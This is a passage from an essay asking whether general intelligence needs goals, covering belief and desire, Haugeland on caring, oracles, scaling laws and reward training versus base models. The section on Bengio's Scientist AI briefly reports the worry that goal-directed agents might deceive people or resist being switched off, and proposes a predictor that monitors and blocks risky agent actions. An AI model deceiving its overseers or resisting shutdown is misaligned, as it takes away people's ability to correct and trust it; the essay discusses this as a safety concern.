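Conner is right about the logic, but the oxygen example also shows that a requirement for people may not apply to machines, since calculators do long division without oxygen. To exclude machines, he would need to explain why no system could be generally intelligent without forming goals. Bakshi offers a suitable test, by which a property is necessary for general intelligence only if a system without it would fail in some substantial class of domains, even with enough time and information.

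New situations call for new goals, but these are often sub-goals. When the fire alarm goes off around Minai's robot waiter, nobody has told it to get people to the exits. It can work that out without a wish of its own if it knows that the owner wants the customers to stay alive.

The case is harder when no earlier goal applies. Suppose the restaurant closes for good, and the owner leaves the robot switched on and never comes back. A person would find something else to do, but the robot might stand in the dining room forever unless it had a drive to do something else. That would show a great lack of initiative, but it isn't obvious which problem the robot would be failing to solve. If someone came in and asked what the building could be used for, the robot might have many good ideas. By Bakshi's test, the robot's inactivity is weak evidence that goals of one's own are necessary.

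### Can something believe without wanting anything?

Functionalists, who identify mental states by what they do, offer a more philosophical argument that a system without desires can't even have beliefs. In *Inquiry* (1984), the philosopher Robert Stalnaker defines belief and desire together. To desire something is to be disposed to act in ways that would bring it about if one's beliefs were true. To believe something is to be disposed to act in ways that would satisfy one's desires if that belief and one's other beliefs were true.

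For example, Maya is deciding whether to take an umbrella. She dislikes carrying it, which counts as a cost of 1, and she dislikes getting soaked much more, which counts as a cost of 10. Taking the umbrella is worthwhile if

chance of rain × 10 > 1

so she takes it whenever she thinks the chance of rain is above 10%. Her behaviour therefore reveals something about what she believes. Now remove both dislikes. The two sides of the comparison are 0 and 0 at any chance of rain, so her opinion about the weather no longer affects what she does. If a belief is nothing more than a disposition to satisfy desires, she no longer has one.

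If that is right, a system with no desires has no beliefs, and it would be odd to call a system without beliefs intelligent. But the argument does little to show that agents lack intelligence. Functionalists identify a mental state by the role it plays, regardless of what it feels like or where it came from. A coding agent is disposed to act in ways that would get the game running if its information about the code were correct. On Stalnaker's definitions, that is close to having a desire and some beliefs. The argument applies better to a pure predictor, or to an oracle between questions.

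The answer also depends on what one thinks belief is for. An oracle's information about the weather can guide what people do, as when Maya asks it about rain before deciding whether to take her umbrella, but that doesn't seem enough to make the information a belief. A printed tide table also guides people, and nobody thinks the table believes anything. Presumably a believer also has to revise its information when new evidence comes in and draw conclusions from it, which a machine could do without wanting anything.

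Sutton's own theory allows for this. He divides an agent into four parts: a policy, which chooses actions; a value function; a component that keeps track of the present situation; and a model of what follows from what. He told Patel that the agent learns the model by doing things and seeing what happens, and that reward plays a small but crucial role in it. Knowing that a cup will fall if pushed off a table doesn't depend on whether anyone wants it to fall.

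### The Weather Watchers

Galen Strawson argued against the link between mind and action in his book *Mental Reality* (1994). Atheist Ethicist's *On Desire 2018. Part 19* (2018) quotes the central passage, which describes the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground. They have sensations, thoughts, emotions, beliefs and desires, and they take a deep interest in the local weather. But their bodies can't do anything, and they aren't disposed to behave in any way. Nobody else could ever find out that a Watcher hopes the clouds will clear.

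If Strawson's story makes sense, beliefs and desires can't just be dispositions to act. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, thinks Strawson succeeds on this point.

Sabine Döring and Bahadir Eker deny that the Watchers have desires. On their account, a person desires something only if there is at least one kind of act she hasn't ruled out as useless for bringing it about. That seems too strict. A man watching a cup final on television may know that nothing he does will affect the score and still want his team to win. Döring and Eker could call this a wish, but then it's unclear why a thinking being needs desires in their sense.

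Another defence is that the Watchers would act if they had arms and legs, so they do have the disposition to act. Milligan, in *Whimsical Desires*, answers that if any conditions at all can trigger a disposition, everyone with a desire will automatically have a disposition to act. The claim that desires are dispositions to act would then be true whatever the facts were, and would tell us very little.

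Döring and Eker also hold that nobody can desire what they believe is already true, since there would be nothing left to do about it. Atheist Ethicist compares this to thinking that a magnetic field disappears when a compass breaks and returns when somebody buys a new one. It makes more sense to suppose that the desire was there all along. A chess player still wants to win the tournament while asleep, and a machine that sits idle between questions could likewise have a standing goal.

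The Watchers are good evidence that a mind need not be able to change the world. They don't support the view that a mind needn't want anything, because Strawson gave them desires. The oracle is the opposite case, since it affects the world by answering people but wants nothing.

Suppose one Watcher gradually loses interest in the weather and in everything else. It still sees the clouds darken, and there seems to be no reason why it should stop believing that it's about to rain. But it may stop wondering about tomorrow, or about why the wind always changes before a storm, and after a few years it might understand its surroundings much less well than its neighbours do. That would support a link between wanting and learning, but it wouldn't show that the Watcher's remaining beliefs weren't real beliefs.

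Atheist Ethicist's *thought experiments on desire* (2018) also describes a case of acting without valuing, the philosopher Warren Quinn's character Radioman. Radioman is disposed to turn on any radio he finds, but he doesn't value doing so or anything that results from it, such as hearing music. He steers toward an outcome as reliably as a thermostat does. These examples show that the three things people mean by having a goal can occur separately.

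| | Steers toward an outcome | Holds the goal itself | Cares about the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Satnav | Yes | No, the driver sets it | No |
| Coding agent | Yes | Not the task; perhaps a standing tendency to help | No accepted test |
| Secretary with a dull conference | Yes | Not this goal, though she has others | About her wages, if not about drainage law |
| Radioman | Yes | Yes | No |
| Weather Watcher | No, it can't affect anything | Yes | Yes |
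| Oracle | Only while answering | No | No |

Being able to steer toward an outcome is probably different from having a mind. The Weather Watcher never achieves anything, so it fails Sutton's test, but it seems to think. The satnav passes a weak version of the test, but nobody thinks it has a mind. When people disagree about whether a machine is intelligent, some may be asking whether it can steer toward an outcome and others whether it has a mind.

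### Whether anything can matter to a machine

In *Understanding Natural Language* (1979), the philosopher John Haugeland wrote that the trouble with artificial intelligence is that computers don't "give a damn". His point was mainly about understanding. To follow ordinary talk, people have to see what is relevant, and Haugeland thought they do this partly because things matter to them.

One of Haugeland's examples is a person who left a raincoat in the bathtub because it was still wet. English grammar allows "it" to mean the bathtub, but everybody knows it means the raincoat, since nobody would put a coat in a bathtub because the bathtub was wet. Another example is a story about a friend whose frightened pet rat ran up the leg of her jeans, so that she had to pull them down in public to rescue it. People find this funny because they can imagine being her. Haugeland thought that something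 that can't be embarrassed would miss the point of the story.

His complaint was fair to the programs of his time. McCarthy describes one of them, MYCIN, which diagnosed bacterial infections of the blood in the 1970s and did better than medical students or practising doctors, as long as people respected its limits. It had entries for bacteria, symptoms and treatments, but none for patients, doctors, hospitals or death. The people who built and used MYCIN knew why an infection was worth treating, but nothing in the program represented that knowledge. Kugele and Franklin describe software tools of this sort as "oblivious to the significance of their labors".

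Unlike MYCIN, language models handle the raincoat sentence easily and can explain why the woman with the rat was embarrassed. They have learned a great deal about what matters to people, because people write about it constantly. Haugeland argued that a system needs to care in order to recognize what is relevant. If a model can do so without caring, that argument fails. Haugeland could reply that knowing that something matters to people is different from having it matter to you. That is true, but it describes something the model lacks without showing that intelligence requires it.

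Among people too, the one who cares more about an outcome may not be the better judge of what is relevant to it. A devoted father may put honey in his baby's bottle because he doesn't know that honey can give infants botulism. A pharmacist who is bored with her job and thinking about her holiday will see the danger and tell him to stop. If she cared more, she would be more persistent, and might ring him the next day to check.

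A defender of Haugeland might say that the pharmacist's knowledge ultimately comes from people who cared, such as the doctors who investigated why babies were falling ill. The same is true of everything a language model knows about danger. This is a good point about where such knowledge comes from, and it suggests that a world without caring beings would contain little of it. But the pharmacist could understand the doctors' findings without doing the research herself.

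### An oracle asked an ambiguous question

The story of the original oracle at Delphi shows that a correct answer can be useless. According to Herodotus, King Croesus of Lydia asked it whether he should attack Persia, and heard that if he did, he would destroy a great empire. He attacked, and the empire he destroyed was his own, so the answer was accurate. An oracle that only had to be accurate could always reply like that, since any question has many true answers that don't help the person asking.

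Sutton's argument is strongest here. Suppose a stranger asks an oracle, "Is the bridge safe?" The bridge will hold a person but not a loaded lorry, and the oracle doesn't know how the stranger is travelling. The question has no single correct answer until somebody settles what it means. Replying that the bridge is safe for cats would be true but unhelpful. To pick a helpful reply, the oracle has to rank the possible replies by more than whether they are true.

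The oracle can get one by working out what is at stake for the stranger. Say that 80% of the people who ask are walking and 20% are driving lorries. A wrong "yes" costs a lorry driver 1,000, a wrong "no" costs a walker 5 for the detour, and having to answer a question first costs anyone 1. The average costs are

"Yes": 0.2 × 1,000 = 200

"No": 0.8 × 5 = 4

"Are you walking or driving?": 1

So the oracle should ask. If only one person in 10,000 were driving a lorry, the expected loss from answering "yes" would be 0.1, and the oracle should say yes without asking.

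Only the stranger stands to lose anything in this calculation. The oracle needs to know that people don't want to drown, but it doesn't have to fear drowning. A person indifferent to the stranger could do the same calculation, so the oracle doesn't have to care about anything to decide what matters.

A helpful oracle still needs a goal in the weak sense. A malicious oracle could do the same arithmetic and choose the reply that costs the stranger 200. Something has to make the helpful one choose the lowest figure, and a rule that does this steers it toward an outcome. So Chen and colleagues are wrong if they think their oracle has no goals at all. It has at least the goal of giving useful answers, though its makers may have given it that goal. The goal is important because an oracle without it would be as dangerous to consult as the one Croesus trusted.

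Someone who thinks intelligence needs goals of its own could point to questions where the people asking haven't settled what they want. For example, a town council might ask the oracle what to do with an old railway yard. Half the council wants houses, the other half wants a park, and neither half would change its mind if it knew more. The oracle can tell them what each plan would cost, who would use the park and how much rents would fall, and it could suggest building houses on one side and a park on the other. But if the council still disagreed, the oracle would have no shared ranking of the options to follow, and it would have to stop there or choose at random.

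A human planner might recommend the park because she loves trees. She would get further than the oracle only by adding her own preference, and the council could reasonably ask why that preference should count. If there are facts about which plan is better, an oracle that answers every question correctly can already state them, and if there aren't, the planner hasn't worked out anything the oracle missed.

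## What data processing at scale has achieved

Language models start out as systems that only predict text, and unlike oracles, AIXI and Block's machine, they exist. If prediction alone made a real machine generally intelligent, the argument against data-processing systems would fail, whatever people think about oracles.

### The case for scale

Supporters of scale argue that predicting text well requires modelling whatever the text describes. Suppose a model has read a shop receipt up to the word "total". If it considers 1,000 amounts equally likely, its error on the total is −log(0.001), or about 6.9. A model that adds up the prices can put nearly all its probability on the right amount, so its error is close to zero. No training set contains every possible receipt, so a network that learns to add will predict totals better than one that only remembers receipts.

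Training won't necessarily produce a network that adds, because a model could also lower its error by learning that most receipts from a café come to about £4. Someone has to test the model on an unusual receipt to find out which it has learned.

The other part of the case is that the error falls steadily as models and their training texts grow. Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula to the results of more than 400 training runs:

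average error = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

- N is the number of weights in the model.
- D is the number of tokens in its training text.
- E is the error that would remain with unlimited weights and text, because nobody can predict exactly what a person will write next.
- A/N^α is the extra error from having too few weights.
- B/D^β is the extra error from having too little text.

They estimated β at about 0.28. Ten times as much text therefore divides the last term by

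10^0.28 ≈ 1.9.

The effect on the total is much smaller. Hoffmann and colleagues' own model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion weights and 1.4 trillion tokens of text. With the more precise values that *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) recovered from the original paper's source files, the formula gives

1.69 + 0.09 + 0.14 = 1.92

and with 14 trillion tokens

1.69 + 0.09 + 0.07 = 1.85.

The probability the model typically gives the right token rises from about 15% to 16%, and even a perfect predictor would reach only about 18%. But a large gain in ability can change the average very little. For example, if one token in a thousand is the total on a receipt, learning to add lowers the average error by only about 0.007.

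According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the formula showed that most large models of the time had too little training text for their size, and that about 20 tokens per weight made the best use of a fixed training budget. Developers now often use far more tokens per weight to get a small model that is cheap to run. LLaMA-3.2-3b, for example, was trained on nine trillion tokens, nearly 3,000 per weight.

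The formula is less reliable as a forecast. *Chinchilla Scaling* refitted it to 240 of the original runs and put E at 1.82 instead of 1.69. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that it predicts the error of much larger runs poorly, and that the predictions get worse as the gap in computation grows. Halving the data term also takes about 12 times as much text, so the formula gives little reason to expect intelligence from scale if intelligence requires sample efficiency. Supporters of scale can accept this because they claim that the abilities will come, without claiming that they will take little data or computation.

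### Proofs and long tasks

The best systems of 2026 have many of those abilities. In July 2025 the research institute Epoch AI introduced the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and the best model solved about 5% of that tier. In September 2026 QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* reported that GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% and then solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch had corrected the set between the two scores, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can't account for most of the difference.

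On 6 October 2026, in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. They include a claimed proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem that, unlike those in FrontierMath, has no known answer. Many of the manuscripts come with proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. OpenAI says the others could contain errors, and mathematicians have had little time to look for them.

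METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of a task by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes in half of its attempts. For GPT-5, released in August 2025, the horizon was roughly three hours. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, which METR tested in March 2026, it was at least 16 hours, and METR says it can't reliably measure longer horizons with its tasks. The tasks are mostly in software, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean the model could do two days' work in any office job.

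These results are hard to explain as the retrieval of stored answers. But they don't show that prediction is enough, because developers also train such models heavily by reinforcement learning. Anyone who thinks intelligence needs something like motivation can attribute the results to the reward. Researchers have to look at base models to test prediction alone.

### Many attempts with a base model

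Base models do much worse on a single attempt than the same models after reward training. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares them over many attempts, counting a problem as solved if at least one attempt is right.

This changes the comparison a lot. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts is

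1 − 0.99^256 ≈ 92%.

Suppose a test has two problems, and the base model has a 1% chance of solving each. Reward training raises its chance on one to 60% but lowers its chance on the other to zero. With a single attempt at each problem, the reward-trained model solves 30% of the problems on average and the base model 1%. With 256 attempts at each, the base model solves 92% on average and the reward-trained model 50%.

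Yue and colleagues found a similar pattern in several families of models. On the Minerva mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9% more of the problems than its reward-trained version when both had 128 attempts. On a harder exam, a base model could solve nearly all the problems that its reward-trained version solved. In one training run, the score on a single attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. Yue and colleagues conclude that reward training, as developers usually do it, makes a model more likely to find solutions it could already reach. Their tests on code and images suggest the same, but the models in those tests had already had some training beyond prediction, so only the mathematics results are about true base models.

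*What RL Brings to Reasoning* (Zhang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared a newer base model, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, with a reward-trained version of it on 120 problems from the AIME, an American competition for strong high-school students.

| Attempts per problem | Base model | After reward training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.3% | 19.8% |
| 16 | 31.0% | 39.4% |
| 64 | 43.3% | 51.9% |
| 256 | 61.6% | 61.4% |

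Some of the base model's late successes may be luck. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a program that guessed at random would get

1 − 0.999^256 ≈ 23%

of the problems right within 256 attempts. A model that can rule out most of the numbers would do better still without solving anything. Yue and colleagues were aware of the danger and read the working for some of the problems that the models hardly ever got right. On a set of school-level problems, the base model had at least one sound solution for 24 out of 25. On the AIME it was five out of six, leaving out one unclear case. These are small samples, but they suggest that most of the successes they checked were real.

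Two smaller studies had similar results. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 problems that a model solved only after reward training, and found that the base model could solve all of them within 64 attempts. *What Broke & Why* (2026) reports that on a 30-problem test with 64 attempts per problem, the base model solved 20 and the reward-trained model 19. The developers then cancelled a longer training run.

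Yue and colleagues also tested a small model trained to predict solutions written by a stronger reasoning model. It solved problems that its base model failed to solve even in many attempts. So learning to predict better text can extend what a model can do. But the stronger model that wrote the text had itself been trained on reward.

### Whether longer training adds something new

Some researchers dispute that reward only brings out abilities a model already has. In *ProRL*, Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025) trained a small model for over 2,000 steps on a wide mixture of problems, including logic puzzles and science questions. They reported that it solved some problems that the starting model failed on every attempt. *What Broke & Why* doesn't rule this out, because it didn't test the longer training. But ProRL's starting model had already learned from a reward-trained model's solutions, so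 it wasn't a pure predictor of ordinary text.

Yang (2026), in *What Outcome RL Buys*, examined 20 reward-trained models, including a later version of ProRL, and split their gains into three parts: finishing answers before running out of tokens, being right more often when they finish, and solving problems that the starting model got wrong in all eight tries. Solving these previously unsolved problems added at most 2.1 percentage points on any of four sets of physics and mathematics problems. On physics, finishing in time explained the ProRL model's whole gain at the length limit used in its training. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only a reward-trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up. However, eight tries is not many, and all 20 models, like ProRL, started from models that already wrote out long reasoning.

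The best evidence that reward can build something new comes from an experiment with an artificial language. In *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training*, Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe (2026) trained a small model from scratch to rewrite strings of letters one step at a time, using fixed rules such as "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a". They then rewarded it for reducing long strings to a single target letter, checking only the format and the final letter.

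On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 problems, even with 1,024 attempts at each. After reward training, it could solve problems at those levels within 16 attempts. It had discovered shortcuts that combine several rules in one step, such as turning "bae" straight into "a". The researchers had written all the training data, so they knew it contained none of these shortcuts. In a second experiment, they taught Qwen3-4B to simplify logic circuits one step at a time. Reward training again led the model to shortcuts, which let it solve problems it had hardly ever solved before that training.

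The hard problems were hard because a limit of 256 tokens left no room for the ordinary step-by-step solution. With more room, the base model might have solved some of them the slow way. Still, finding a valid shortcut is a real achievement. A schoolchild who could add the numbers from 1 to 100 one by one learns something by noticing that they form 50 pairs that each sum to 101.

Some evidence from inside the models supports this. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) identified 13 internal features linked to reasoning that were close to zero early in reward training and grew during it. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) accepts that reward can help create abilities, but attributes them to the whole process, in which the system also searches, interacts with something or receives new information.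 That seems right for the letter-rewriting model. The reward favoured good shortcuts over bad ones, but the model first had to find them by chance.

The usual kind of reward training seems mainly to make models more efficient at what they could already do, at least in the small and medium-sized models that researchers can study openly. Longer training may also combine old skills into new ones. Nobody outside OpenAI can check how much of GPT-6 Astra's mathematics its base model could have done with enough attempts.

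### Who picks the right attempt

A base model that solves a problem at least once in 256 attempts may also have produced up to 255 wrong answers. At a 1% success rate, 256 attempts include two or three right answers on average, but an attempt picked at random still has a 1% chance of being right.

For some problems, a machine can pick out a correct answer from several attempts. Lean can check a proof, and a computer can run a program to see whether it works. When there is no such check, one simple method is to take the most common answer. Zhang and colleagues tried this with 16 attempts at each of their 120 AIME problems. The base model had at least one right answer for 36 problems, but its most common answer was right for only 20. For the reward-trained model, the figures were 48 and 31.

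Yue and colleagues give a model many attempts to find out which problems it can ever answer correctly. The method is fair for that purpose, and they don't recommend it as a way to work. But a student who hands in 256 different answers and asks the teacher to mark the best one hasn't shown that she can solve the problem, because solving it includes knowing which answer to trust.

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, found a way for a base model to do some of this picking itself, with no reward and no answer key. Their method favours whole solutions that the model considers likely. Suppose a model starts an algebra problem by factoring 40% of the time, and then always continues in the same way. The other 60% of the time it starts by expanding, and then splits evenly among three continuations, each with a probability of 20%. Choosing the likeliest first step would lead to expanding.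 But if we square the probabilities of the complete solutions, factoring gets

0.4² = 0.16

and expanding gets

3 × 0.2² = 0.12.

Factoring now wins, because it leads to the single most likely solution. Karan and Du used the fourth power, which exaggerates such differences further.

Nobody can list every possible solution to a real problem, so the program approximates doing so by revising solutions. The model writes part of a solution, and the program picks a random point in it and has the model rewrite everything after that point. The program then compares the probabilities the model assigns to the old and new versions, and usually keeps the more probable one. It does this ten times for each section of the answer, which takes about nine times as many tokens as writing the answer once.

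On a set of 500 competition problems, a Qwen model that specialises in mathematics scored 49.6% without the method, 74.8% with it, and 78.5% with reward training instead. Making the base model choose likelier tokens at each step was enough to raise its score to 69.0%, so much of the method's gain doesn't depend on its more sophisticated part. On a programming test, the method scored 57.3% and the reward-trained model 53.7%, but this comparison is slightly unfair to the reward-trained model because its reward training used only mathematics problems.

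The method works less well on harder problems. Zhang and colleagues tried it with Qwen3-4B on the 2024 AIME, where it scored 9.6%, against 10.0% for ordinary sampling and 23.1% for the reward-trained model. More of its answers repeated themselves or ran out of tokens. A solution to which a model assigns high probability is often right when the problem is familiar, but on a hard problem it may be a common mistake.

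### What the reward changed

Zhang and colleagues also looked for the source of the reward-trained model's advantage. They generated text with the base model, but wherever the two models' most likely next tokens differed, they used the reward-trained model's token. This replaced only about 4% of the tokens but recovered about 90% of the gain. Making the base model start with "Alright", as the reward-trained model nearly always did, alone recovered 35%.

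Many of the changes only affected wording, but some came at important points in the reasoning. In one solution, after the model had added 404 and 405, the base model would have continued to the next step. The reward-trained model chose "Wait" instead, and the solution went on to consider whether it had counted something twice. When the researchers inserted "Wait" into the base model's answers by a fixed rule, its score fell from 10.0% to 4.5%, because the rule also interrupted reasoning that was going well.

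This matters for premise 2 because deciding when to doubt one's own reasoning seems to need something more sensitive than the short rule that was enough to tell the potter where to test her glaze. In this case reward supplied it, which gives some support to a link between efficiency and reward, but not to one between efficiency and hunger or fear.

On long tasks, the difference between efficiency and ability may disappear. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and one mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish about one attempt in 23,000. With 99.9% accuracy, it will finish more than one in three. The first model is arguably able to do the task, but it succeeds too rarely to be useful. If reward makes models more reliable at steps they already know, it could account for much of their success on tasks that take a person a whole day, even if it taught them nothing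 new.

Base models aren't a perfect test of intelligence without wants either. Qwen's developers have included mathematics text written by earlier Qwen models, some of which had been trained using rewards, and recent text from the internet includes a good deal of chatbot writing. Even the knowledge in older text comes from people who cared about finding it out.

### A predictor designed to have no goals

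A better test would be a system designed from the start to be as capable as possible without goals. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, and colleagues proposed one in February 2025, in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. They proposed it because they worry that a highly capable agent with goals might deceive people or resist being switched off. They think a system that only explains and predicts would have no reason to do either.

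The proposed "Scientist AI" has one part that produces theories to explain what people have observed, and another that weighs those theories to answer questions with probabilities. If two theories fit the evidence about a new drug equally well and only one implies that the drug is safe, the system should put the chance that it is safe at about 50%. This is similar to Solomonoff induction, but it uses a trained network because considering every program is impossible.

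The Scientist AI is meant to treat a statement as something a person said and infer why they said it, whereas an ordinary language model would continue people's lies and mistakes. If a company writes that its drug is safe, one explanation is that the drug is safe, and another is that the company wants to sell it.

Bengio and colleagues think such a system could help scientists choose the experiments that would best distinguish between the remaining theories. They also suggest using it to supervise AI agents. It would estimate the chance that an action would cause harm and block the action if that chance was too high. In both cases people supply the purpose, such as which disease to study or how much risk to accept.

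In June 2025 Bengio launched LawZero, a non-profit organisation, to develop the idea. The proposal is a research plan without results from a large working system, so it isn't yet evidence that a mind without goals would be generally intelligent. But it makes the question easier to test. Premise 2 would be much less plausible if a Scientist AI matched reward-trained agents on difficult, unfamiliar problems, and much more plausible if it kept falling behind however much data and computation it had. It would also be useful to see how it ranks the theories it could consider.

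### Approximation and intelligence

Critics think the successes of language models are weaker evidence of intelligence than they seem. Marcus and his co-authors argue that people who announce AGI mistake an increasingly good statistical approximation of intelligence for intelligence itself. They compare the models to pigeons that learned to pick out photographs with people in them. The pigeons could do this even with new photographs, but that doesn't show they could reason flexibly about people.

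The most worrying example comes from tests of AI models on medical questions. The models stayed accurate when researchers removed information they should have needed, yet small changes to the questions disrupted their answers. This raises the suspicion that the models had seen the questions before.

But a system that only approximates a task may still be intelligent, depending on how far its success extends beyond its training data. If a network's approximation of addition gives the right total for every receipt anyone tries, being an approximation no longer counts against it. The evidence on how far such success extends is mixed. The medical tests support Marcus, while GPT-6 Astra's results on the unfamiliar ARC-AGI-3 games don't.

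Marcus and his co-authors also say that today's models lack persistent goals and struggle with long chains of reasoning. They published this in early 2026, and METR's later measurements make the claim about long reasoning hard to defend. The claim about goals may still be true. But Marcus and his co-authors treat goal-directed behaviour as part of the original meaning of AGI and cite Legg and Hutter, in whose formula the goals come from the environment.

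Language models had already proved some of the open conjectures left by the mathematician Paul Erdős. One reply, citing the mathematician Terence Tao, is that the models did this mainly by quickly searching and recombining known techniques, and that some of the problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. This is a sensible warning about any particular proof, but as a general objection it would also count against mathematicians, who spend a lot of their time recombining known techniques. OpenAI's 722 manuscripts will be a better test once mathematicians have worked out which of them contain new ideas.

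### Problems that people have already structured

Roitblat (2025) raises a different objection in *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence*, and better results may not answer it. He thinks people do most of the intelligent work before the machine starts. They choose the problem, decide how to represent it, collect the data, design the network and define success. The machine then adjusts numbers until the score is good. He calls this dependence on people "anthropogenic debt", and compares crediting the machine to praising a marathon runner who drove to within a few feet of the finish.

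His argument relies on a distinction between well-structured problems, such as chess, which have clear goals, known moves and a way to check the answer, and ill-structured problems, which lack these. Protecting Venice from the sea is ill structured because someone has to decide whether to raise the city, build barriers or try to slow climate change, and there may be no definite way to tell afterwards whether the choice was right.

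Solving even a puzzle with a clear answer can depend on seeing it in the right way. One example is whether 31 dominoes can cover the 62 squares left on a chessboard after two opposite corners are removed. Someone could try millions of arrangements, or notice that opposite corners have the same colour, so removing them leaves 32 squares of one colour and 30 of the other. Each domino covers one square of each colour, so it can't be done. Roitblat says current models can repeat an insight like this if someone has written it down, but couldn't have one themselves.

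That last claim looks much weaker than it did in 2025. The answer to an open problem isn't in the training text, and a proof that passes Lean's checks is correct however the model found it. Roitblat is right that success doesn't reveal the method, but it's hard to say what would count as evidence of insight if proving new theorems doesn't.

His list of human contributions also proves less than he thinks. We give Einstein credit for his work even though he didn't design his own brain or invent most of the mathematics he used, and teachers had carefully structured the problems he learned from.

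The complaint about structure is stronger. The achievements of 2026 are mostly in areas where people can state the problem exactly and a computer can check the result. A conjecture is about as well structured as a problem can be, and METR's tasks need a definite way to score them. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents unpublished questions from AI research. The agents did all the engineering, but the scientists who had originally worked on the questions rejected both of the resulting papers. Two papers are too few to show a lasting limit, and newer models may do better. But the agents failed at the part that nobody had structured for them, as Roitblat would expect.
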